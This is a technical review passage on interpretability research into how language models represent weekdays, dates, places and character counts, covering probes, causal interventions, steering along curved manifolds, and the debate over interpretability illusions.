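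Engels and colleagues also built up explanations of the activations one function at a time. They drew a grid with the starting day on one axis and the duration on the other, and coloured each cell by the top three components of the part not yet explained. Stripes along one axis indicate a missing function of the starting day, stripes along the other a function of the duration, and diagonal stripes a function of the answer. They then added a suitable function and repeated the process. One function, which they labelled "tomorrow", marked a duration of one day. Across layers 17 to 29 of Mistral, the circle for the answer explained a growing share of the activations.

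They used the same regression to find where the model computes the answer. For each of the ten attention heads with the largest effect on the answer, they measured how much of the head's output the starting day and duration explained, first alone and then with the answer added. On weekday prompts, adding the answer raised the share explained from 95% to 96% for a head in layer 18, and from 39% to 73% for a head in layer 28. They concluded that the model's MLPs, the sublayers that process each token separately, compute the answer before layer 25, and that attention heads do not compute it.

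Adding the answer would increase the share explained somewhat by chance. The starting day and duration leave 36 dimensions of variation across the 49 prompts, and the answer can fit six of them. If the remaining variation were random, the answer would therefore explain a sixth of it on average. For the head in layer 28, that would be an increase of 10 points, compared with the 34 observed. A head in layer 19 does not fit the conclusion well. On month prompts, adding the answer raised its share from 40% to 66%, and chance would account for about 5 points of that increase.

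### The Manifold Probe

Explanation via regression needs a list of functions from the researcher. For a continuous variable such as a release date, the right functions may not be obvious, and each value may have too few examples for a reliable centroid. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a method, the Manifold Probe, that learns the functions from the data. It assumes that an activation is a sum of two parts:

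x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

Here z is the value of the concept, such as the year, and ξ is everything else about the text. As z changes, φ(z) moves along the feature manifold, which can bend through several dimensions:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Each f is a function of the year, and each u is a direction in activation space. An ordinary linear probe predicts z itself. The Manifold Probe looks for a function f that a linear readout w·x + b can predict well, and fits f, w and b together by minimising

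Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The sum runs over the training examples. The second term penalizes large weights. The third penalizes sharp bends in f, which discourages f from fitting the noise in individual examples. The method also requires f to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because otherwise setting f and w to zero would make all three terms zero. After finding f₁, the method finds the best f₂ that is uncorrelated with f₁, and so on.

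The problem has an exact solution. Modell writes f as a weighted sum of fixed smooth bumps called B-splines, with weights β. Let H be the matrix of the bumps' values, with one row per example, and X the matrix of activations, both with their means subtracted. For any given f, the best w is the solution of a ridge regression, whose predictions are AHβ, where

A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ

Substituting this into the objective leaves an expression in β alone:

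βᵀMβ, with M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S

The matrix S expresses the smoothness penalty in terms of β. Minimising this expression while keeping the variance of f at one gives the generalised eigenvalue problem

Mβ = νΣβ, with Σ = HᵀH/n

where n is the number of examples. The eigenvector with the smallest ν gives f₁, the next gives f₂, and so on. In practice, Modell alternates between fitting w and fitting β, which leads to the same solution and makes it easier to choose the strengths of the penalties from the data.

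The directions then come from a weighted average of the activations:

u_k = (1/n) Σ f_k(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean activation. This works because the functions are uncorrelated with each other, so the contributions of the other directions average to zero. The unrelated content averages to zero too, provided that it is independent of z. The vector w is the best direction for reading f_k, while u_k is the direction along which the activation moves when f_k changes. The two can differ when the activation holds other information.

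Independence is a strong assumption for real data. For example, there are no hip-hop songs from the 1950s. The average activation for a year reflects the styles common in that year, so the fitted curve may mix time with genre.

### Dates and places in Llama 2 7B

Modell tried the probe on 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and on 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The prompts were short names such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" and "Lake of the Ozarks", and the activations came from the last token. Modell used half of each dataset for training and half for testing.

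At every layer, the most predictable function of time was close to the year itself. Readouts fitted to half of the works also predicted further functions of time on the other half, which is evidence of a special code. The bend in a plot of the first two functions is not evidence of one, because the first function rises steadily and any second function uncorrelated with it must change sign at least twice, which forces the plot to bend. For places, three functions were considerably more predictable than the rest, and the best was more predictable than latitude or longitude. An ordinary probe trained to predict latitude and longitude would have missed that function.

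Any rotation of the functions f describes the same manifold, so Modell used varimax, a standard method, to find one that was easier to interpret. Varimax rotates the functions so that each is close to zero over most of its range. The five rotated functions of time were concentrated on particular decades, and many of the 32 rotated functions of place were concentrated on single states. Modell concludes that the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many US states, are approximately linearly separable in the activations.

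The separation is rough when the labels are decades. The rotated functions have test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44, so the readouts leave more than half of the variance unexplained. Even these values may be too high, because the prompts include artists' names. If works by one artist appear in both the training and test halves, the probe can use the artist's identity to date a song.

The method also needs a lot of data. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, so the training half contains only 3.6 works or 2.1 places per coordinate. Modell expects that the largest current models might require tens of thousands of examples, and suggests reducing the activations with PCA first when fewer are available. The probe adds little for weekdays, because the seven centroids already contain everything that a function of seven values can express. For dates, Modell also steered the model along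 the fitted curve, which tests whether moving along the curve changes the model's output.

### Counting the characters in a line

The line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues combines labels with SAE-like latents and an analysis of the model's weights. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word fits. For example, if the limit is 50 characters and the line has 42, "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not. The model receives only tokens, which carry no character counts. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that the model predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

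They first tried to understand the mechanism with only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They had not distinguished the line's width from the current character count, did not expect the width to be represented only on newline tokens, and started with one-dimensional regression probes. They identified the right variables with the help of latents from a learned dictionary. They then measured each latent's average activation at every character count and found the ten that cover the count.

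Once the researchers knew to look for the count, a linear probe after layer 1 predicted it with an R² of 0.985. The centroids form the twisting curve that the ten latents cover, though the probe result alone could wrongly suggest that the model represents the count along a line. The simple counting code above would also allow a perfect linear probe, and six components would explain 91% of its variance, compared with 95% for Haiku's curve, so neither the probe's success nor the shape of the curve is enough to identify the code.

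Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with one output for each of the 150 counts, and its typical error was 5 characters. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the linear probe's R² would imply about the same error, so the bends do not seem to help much in reading out the count.

They propose two other reasons for the bends. On a single line, 150 equally spaced counts would require some activations to be far longer than others, and the model's normalisation steps would make this worse. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while keeping all activations similar in length. It also lets the model compare two counts by rotating one curve relative to the other.

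The classifier's output for a given count was highest at that count, fell on either side, and then rose slightly again farther away. Gurnee and colleagues call these ripples ringing and explain them with a model of points on a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This arrangement needs many dimensions, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the lowest-frequency waves, which produces ripples. Ripples also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with near neighbours attracting each other and all other pairs repelling. The explanation is closely related to the mathematics behind the horseshoe effect, and it suggests that the ripples come from the limited number of dimensions rather than from something peculiar to counting.

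### How attention heads compare the count with the line width

An attention head uses a score to set how much it draws from each earlier token. The score is the dot product of a query, which is the current token's activation multiplied by one matrix, and a key, which is the earlier token's activation multiplied by another. In this task, the current token's activation encodes the character count i, and an earlier newline token's activation encodes the line width k on a similar curve.

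In the residual stream, the probe vectors for counts and widths are most similar when i = k, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Certain "boundary heads" change this. After their query and key matrices, the similarity reaches almost 1, and its maximum lies where the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues call this twisting. A circle gives a simplified picture. If the head rotates one curve relative to the other, the score is proportional to

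cos(ω(k − i − s))

where ω sets how much of the circle one character covers and s depends on the rotation. The score is highest when k − i = s, which means that s characters remain in the line. If the count and the width each lay on a single line, the score would be a multiple of i·k and would simply grow with both.

The model uses several boundary heads with different values of s. One of them gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, so it could not separate all the counts alone. The sum of three heads' outputs forms a curve that separates every count of remaining characters, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions.

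Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on individual tokens. Its AUC was 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They also traced how the model builds the count. Heads in the first layer attend to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spread their attention over recent tokens. Each head switches at a different distance and corrects for unusually short or long tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

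### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the subspace of the count centroids at one early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. That selectivity is more convincing evidence than their comparison with random subspaces.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example from 42 to other values c:

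x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. They did this at three early layers for the last two tokens, and shifted the count of the second-to-last token to match. Making the change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar swap in the two-dimensional space for characters remaining also controlled the newline prediction.

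Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to find a way to disrupt it. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline attend instead to "@@" in records of code changes, where it acts as a separator. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most left the newline as the top prediction, and the few that strongly disrupted it mostly resembled code or separators.

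It is less clear whether other models use the same operation. Bassi and Tomar looked for it with a twist score, which is one minus the correlation between the distances among centroids before and after a head's query matrix is applied. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B and 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The high-scoring Qwen heads kept the indentation levels in order. For the size of numbers, the highest Qwen score was 0.72, but the high-scoring heads did not keep the numbers in order.

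However, the score measures how much a head distorts distances, and a rotation leaves them all unchanged, so a head that performed a pure rotation, as in the circle example, would score 0. A head could also score high without comparing anything. If one outlying centroid dominates the distances in Qwen's residual stream, a head that discards that centroid's direction will rearrange the distances. A more direct test would follow two related variables, such as the count and the line width, through the query and key matrices of the same head.

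## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

GPT-2 represents weekdays and months in circles, but it can hardly do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that it answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as expected from random guessing (7 and 12). A circle in the activations therefore doesn't prove that the model computes with it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the position on the circle during a run and check whether the answer changes to match.

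### Information that a model holds but does not use

A linear probe can read any direction that separates the labels, including directions that the weights of later layers don't pick up. The probe may also detect something that only correlates with the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

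*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one condition, a probe recovered the right answer from the final layer on 74% of trials where the model had just chosen the wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain tokens in the final layer, but replacing those tokens had no effect on the prediction. The reverse happened in middle layers, where replacing such tokens flipped the prediction even though probes found little information about the count there. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly decodable in all four models tested, but the same directions' control over the predicted words varied between models and was weak in Qwen3 14B.

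One way to test whether a model uses the information in a subspace is to remove that information and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that they found a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is for the task. It also reports that later work required the removal to be complete, leaving no trace of the property, and selective, leaving everything else intact.

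### The weekday and month interventions

Engels and colleagues replaced the old value with a new one. Their prompts were "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", with every combination of starting day or month and duration. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the valid options. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

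| Model | Weekdays, correct of 49 | Months, correct of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

The two larger models' weekday scores are modest, but they depend on the model version and the wording. With a nearly identical prompt, *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 86% for a Llama model and 59% for a Mistral model. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B failed when Engels and colleagues posed the same sums as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

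The intervention takes place at the token that names the day, at one layer at a time:

1. Fit the circular probe P to the top five principal components W of the activations.
2. Choose a new day α′ and find its point on the ideal circle.
3. Replace the activation with the average over all prompts, shifted so that the probe reads exactly the new point.
4. Let the model finish the run, and compare the logits of the old and new answers.

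In symbols, the new activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation and the pseudoinverse P⁺ turns two circle coordinates back into five components. The paper prints the last term as x̄, but x̄ has 4,096 coordinates and the circle point has two, so the mean has to be projected first. Applying the probe to x* then gives circle(α′), as intended.

The new point is computed from the label of the new day, not from an activation in another prompt. Setting everything else to its average matters because the model may also represent the day outside the circle, and a leftover "Monday" there could override the change. If the answer still follows the new day, the two coordinates are sufficient to determine which day the model uses, though the test does not show that they are necessary.

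The score is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, averaged over all patches. If the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the patch changes Monday to Thursday, the difference is the logit of Wednesday minus the logit of Saturday. A negative score means that the patched model favors the new answer on average. Each prompt's day can be changed to six others, or its month to eleven others, which gives 49 × 6 = 294 weekday patches and 144 × 11 = 1,584 month patches.

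Engels and colleagues compared changing the circle with three baselines: copying the top five components from a run with the new day, copying the whole activation from that run, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation, and usually a larger effect than copying the five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token and a change at the day token comes too late.

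The circular patch's advantage over the five-component patch is less informative than it looks because the circular patch also sets the rest of the activation to its average, while the five-component patch leaves the original day's remaining components in place. A matched baseline would copy the five components and set the rest to their average.

The patched activation also retains nothing of the original day. For a given duration, changing Monday to Thursday in an early layer therefore produces nearly the same run as changing Friday to Thursday. The 294 weekday patches contain only about 49 distinct runs and the 1,584 month patches about 144, so the published error bars, which treat every patch as independent, are too narrow.

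The score is the average logit of the other six days minus the logit of the new answer. At layer 8 of Mistral it was −2.58, which would give the new answer 69% of the probability among the seven days if the other six had equal logits. A patch that erased the old day without writing a readable new one would score about 0.

### Positions off the circle

At layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues also moved the point off the circle, which has radius 1. They tried 100 angles at each radius from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the answer with the highest logit each time. They conclude that the angle encodes the day.

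Seven separate readouts could produce the same map. If each day's score is the dot product of the point with that day's direction, the day with the nearest direction scores highest at every radius, and the plane divides into seven wedges. The map is good evidence that the days share a plane, but it does not show that later layers compute an angle.

Work on a closely related model suggests that the models may not use the circle for the addition itself. Feucht and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that patching it changes the answer as intended, at the last token of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. They then patched the contents of such subspaces from one task into another. When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. At layer 18, patches from addition produced the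 predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt raised the probability of 14 and never that of a month. Across such patches, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as correct.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, and the model uses these same 28 for all four tasks. Llama 3.1 8B thus seems to convert the month to a number, add in base 10 and convert the sum back to a month. The circular intervention on Llama 3 8B is also consistent with this account, because a model can read the starting month from a circle and then add without using the circle.

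### Using the plane found by clustering

One experiment combined the clustering search with the intervention. At layer 8 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues projected the activations from the weekday prompts onto the plane spanned by the second and third principal components of the SAE's weekday cluster. The days formed a circle in this plane, so the researchers fitted a circular probe within it and repeated the intervention. They also used both layer-8 probes unchanged at nearby layers.

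| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Score at layer 8 | Score at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| On the top five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| In the plane of the SAE cluster | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A plane found in ordinary text, without labels or a task, therefore contains most of the information the model needs to identify the day. This is better evidence for the circle than the other probe's higher score, because a fixed plane leaves less room for overfitting. The researchers still needed labels to place the days within the plane, and they had picked this cluster because it looked like a circle.

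The difference at layer 6 is large. A score of 0.029 is what one would expect if the patch erased the old day without writing a new one. This may happen because the five-component probe is fitted to find directions that give the day with little interference from other variation, such as the duration. The formula then writes the new day along those directions, which may be tilted away from the ones the activation normally moves along when the day changes. Such a tilt could work at layer 8 but fail at layer 6, whereas the SAE probe's directions cannot tilt out of its plane.

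Engels and colleagues see the result as a hint that the SAE found a truer, or at least more robust, feature. The amount of data could also explain it, because the SAE was trained on over a billion tokens and the principal components came from 49 prompts. Using PCA to fit a plane to weekday tokens from ordinary text would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also covers only one SAE, one model and one task.

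### Adding noise to the subspace

Tiblias and colleagues damaged the representation instead of rewriting it. They used the subspace that supervised multidimensional scaling had found for dates or times and added random noise within it:

x′ = x + W⁺ε

Here ε is a list of m independent Gaussian numbers, and W⁺ maps it back into the full activation space. They did this in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, at the last token of the date or time, on the three tasks the models had answered best.

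Accuracy fell steadily as noise in the subspace grew, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect, while noise in the whole activation reduced accuracy much more. Noise in the subspace also distorted the arrangement of dates at the last token of the prompt, although the arrangement was still roughly visible. Noise in later layers had a weaker effect, perhaps because information about the date had already reached other tokens.

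The result shows that the model needs information from this subspace, but random subspaces are a weak control here, as in Bassi and Tomar's swaps. A harder control would add noise of the same length along directions that encode something else about the token. The experiment also doesn't test whether the months lie on a circle, because noise that makes January hard to distinguish from February would hurt the model even if the twelve months had unrelated directions.

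As further evidence, Tiblias and colleagues report that better geometric fit correlated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51), but only in the three Llama models that performed above chance. Tasks with few distinct labels, such as one using the four seasons, get very high fit scores for reasons unrelated to the model, so differences between tasks could produce some of this correlation.

### Steering release years

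The Manifold Probe learns a curve φ(z) in activation space, with one point for each year z. Modell used it to change when Llama 2 7B would date a song, film or book. The experiment covered 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade. For each target year, layer and work, Modell added a multiple of the corresponding point on a three-dimensional curve to the activation at the last token of the title:

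x′ = x + 100φ(z)

This came to 2,240 interventions per prompt, over 3 million in total. The measure of success was the probability that the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target. This probability peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and dropped sharply after layer 15. From layer 20 onward, it was the same as in unmodified runs. The best layer and the size of the effect also depended heavily on the target year. The model could almost always still answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

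The layers make sense if the model moves the date from the title to later tokens in the middle of the network, as it does with weekdays. The strength of 100 is harder to reconcile with normal use. The probe estimates φ(z) from the average displacement that year z causes in real activations, so the intervention moves the activation a hundred times as far as the year would. The model can evidently read a year from these directions, but ordinary activations never go that far along them. Modell compared the results only with unmodified runs. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the directions, and steering along a straight line would test whether the curve matters.

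### Dormant pathways

A patch can change the answer as intended even if the model does not normally use the patched subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. A patch along a direction v works only if the two prompts' activations differ along v and a change along v can affect the output. These properties can come from unrelated directions if v is the sum of a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but does not affect the output, and a dormant direction, which can affect the output but has the same value in both prompts. The patch then uses the difference along the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

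Makelov and colleagues show this in a network with three hidden units. The input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose x is 1 and the patch comes from a run with x = 5. Patching along the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives (3, 2, 1) and the same output, 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so we can't distinguish the two patches by their output alone.

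They found the same effect in GPT-2 on unfinished sentences, such as one where Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone. The correct answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. Earlier work had shown that the model carries forward information about whether this name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 plays no significant part. They used DAS to train one direction in the hidden units of that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. In the table, the shift is the percentage of the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name that a patch removes. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

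| What the patch replaces | MLP, shift | MLP, answers flipped | Residual stream, shift | Residual stream, answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot reach the MLP's output. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 activation dimensions are disconnected, because the output has only 768. Replacing the whole activation slightly helps the correct answer. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depends on the disconnected part, which Makelov and colleagues define there as the part that three important attention heads do not read.

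They also found the illusion in 100-dimensional subspaces, so using more dimensions does not remove the problem. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to explain if the direction represents something the model has learned. They recommend patching the residual stream, which every update to a token passes through, and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it.

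### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights filter out, so they see no reason for a good representation to avoid those directions.

They apply the test to the three-unit network, and it rejects the third unit, which is obviously the correct direction. When they remove the disconnected part of that direction without rescaling what remains, only 20% of the patch's effect is left. The misleading direction keeps 40%. If both shortened directions are rescaled to length one, as in the code of Makelov and colleagues, both keep 100%, because only one direction in the network reaches the output. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to separate good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2,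 the MLP has 768 dimensions that reach the output, so the test can tell directions apart.

The other objections are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard a logit shift of 46.7% as a failure to find anything relevant, because it flipped only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half of the shift is a lot for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only have found a direction that returns one particular answer, and they call for separate test examples. The experiment on names already used separate test examples, with different names, places and sentence templates.

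The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual stream direction flipped about 70% of the answers and the MLP direction about 4%. The groups disagree about whether an effect through a normally inactive path reveals something about the model or is an artefact of the method. For claims about what a model normally computes, the random-weights result supports the warning.

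The weekday intervention avoids the main risks because it changes the residual stream, its probe is trained to predict labels rather than to change the output, and replacing the whole activation works at least about as well as changing the circle. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) gives a similar defence of its own patches, which use subspaces chosen to share little information with each other.

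### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between two activations and g the gradient of the output, which says how the output responds to small changes in each coordinate. To a first approximation, replacing the whole activation changes the output by g·Δ, and replacing only the part along a unit vector v changes it by

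(g·v)(v·Δ)

If perpendicular directions span the whole space, their effects add up to g·Δ. One direction's effect can therefore be larger than this total only if the others combined move the output in the opposite direction.

For a single pair of prompts, the best direction lies halfway between g and Δ. If θ is the angle between g and Δ, the effect of this direction is proportional to (1 + cos θ)/2, while that of the whole activation is proportional to cos θ. The direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole activation at 60° and 3.4 times at 80°. At 90°, it still has an effect even though the whole activation has none. This is the dormant pathway, where Δ is the disconnected direction and g is the dormant one.

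Training that rewards a larger effect will favor such directions. On a published benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times that of replacing the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, which removed most of the excess at the point just before the output in fourteen models. Inside the network, ordinary DAS produced effects even at places where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect. A higher DAS score alone is therefore not evidence that a method has isolated a variable better. Feucht and colleagues also relied on DAS, but their transfers between separately trained tasks provide a check that isn't possible with a single task.

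Patches can also create activations that no ordinary text produces, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a check based on this work. It measures a patched activation's distance from the average in units of the usual spread (the Mahalanobis distance) and flags values above 2. That threshold needs care, because a typical sample from a 768-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about 28. Comparing patched activations with ordinary ones held out from the fit would be safer.

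### Controls for a convincing test

The test needs a task the model can do, which rules out GPT-2 for calendar arithmetic. Replacing the whole activation at the same place gives a reference for the effect of replacing only the subspace. If replacing the whole activation has no effect, or much less effect than replacing the subspace, the subspace result needs another explanation.

Researchers should test removing the value as well as replacing it. For the weekdays, they would set only the circle coordinates to their average and leave the rest of the activation alone. If the model still answers correctly, it has another source for the day. If it gets worse at unrelated tasks, the removal was not selective.

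Control directions should have as much natural variance as the candidate subspace, and the changes along them should be equally large. Control prompts should also match the test prompts. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), for example, compares time-of-day phrases with weather and mood phrases that have the same number of tokens. Results should include both the logit difference and the share of answers that change to the intended value, since GPT-2's MLP direction shifted many logits but flipped few answers.

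The probe should also be fitted on different examples from the ones used for patching. Engels and colleagues fitted the circle to the same 49 weekday prompts that they patched. To test whether the geometry alone can specify a day, one could fit the circle without any prompts about Thursday, then patch in Thursday's predicted position.

The most direct control for the shape would be to fit the probe with the seven days in a scrambled order and repeat the intervention, but none of these experiments does this. With five components, a scrambled circle can also fit well, and intervening with a point on it could still push the activation towards the right day. If the scrambled circle worked as well as the one in calendar order, the intervention would show that the model reads the day from those components, but not that it uses a circle.

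## Testing whether positions between the known values mean anything

The weekday interventions mostly move an activation to the position of another day, so they don't show what a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday would mean. Fitting a curve through the seven centroids doesn't show this either, because any such curve includes points between them. Nor does the mixture index, which gives a continuous ring and seven tight clusters almost the same score. *Spokes, not a Ring* names two kinds of evidence that would help: text that naturally produces activations between the days, and later layers that use those activations as intermediate values.

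What counts as an intermediate value depends on the concept. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that this direction changes continuously with the value. The representation then has the same topology as the concept. For example, times of the week form a circle, so their directions form a loop, while the names of the days are seven separate values, represented by seven separate points. The centroids for the seven days can be in the same places in both cases.

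### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues tested continuity in Mistral 7B by adding phrases such as "very early" and "very late" to weekdays. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. An angle that encoded the time of the week would produce this pattern, because late Monday comes just before early Tuesday. The "weekend" tokens in their SAE circles also seem to support a continuous code, but a reconstruction that adds a Saturday latent to a Sunday latent would land between those days even without one.

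Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B between activation centroids at layer 19. For each concept, they sorted the activations into 5 to 10 bins by value, computed each bin's centroid, and placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between neighbouring centroids. They then added the shift for each point to the activation of one base prompt. For temperature, the prompt ended with "which is", and they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". They report that the output changed smoothly and predictably, including between Wednesday and Thursday.

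### Curved and straight paths

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) compares steering along a curve with steering along a straight line. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took activations from layer 28 of 32. They reduced these to 64 principal components, averaged the activations for each correct answer to get a centroid, and fitted a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) through the centroids. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along either the spline or the straight line between the two centroids. They averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

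To judge whether an output was natural, they took the model's probabilities for the seven days, plus one class for all other tokens, in unmodified runs. They averaged these by correct answer and fitted a second spline through the square roots of the probabilities. A path's score is the average distance of its outputs from this output curve, where the distance between distributions p and q is

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

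Identical distributions have a distance of 0, so lower scores are better. In the table, the middle pair of columns gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The last pair comes from the reverse experiment, in which Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely those activations followed the spline. The straight line is the baseline.

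| Concept | Score, straight | Score, spline | Correlation, straight | Correlation, spline | R², straight line | R², activations found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Along the spline, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day.

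These results show that the straight line is a poor route between distant days, but they provide little evidence about the stretches between neighbouring days. On a regular heptagon of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes 0.22 from the centre and far from every other day, while the curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. A path made of straight segments from each day to the next would also pass through them and would never be more than 0.10 from the circle. If this path scored as well as the spline, the spline's advantage would come from passing through the known days in order, not from the curve between them. The standard of natural output also provides little evidence about these stretches, because the output curve is itself a spline through averages for the known values.

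Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small video model of a car driving up a hill, where every position between two others is a real one. Halfway along the straight path, the model produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while following the curve produced a car moving smoothly up the hill. This is better evidence for meaningful intermediate points than the weekday result, although it comes from a different kind of model.

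### Steering an inferred average

A similar test is possible in a language model if the concept is a number that the model has to infer. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a bell curve with a fixed mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that bell curve. When the standard deviation was 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth, curved line.

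Sarfati and colleagues then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. When they steered in a straight line, the output's spread was far too large by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along a spline through the centroids also moved the mean to 500 but kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. The spline again passed through the centroids of known values, spaced 50 apart, so part of its advantage may come from those centroids. Linear probes provide more direct evidence about positions between the known values. The researchers trained one probe direction for each mean and found that they could approximate the direction for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400.

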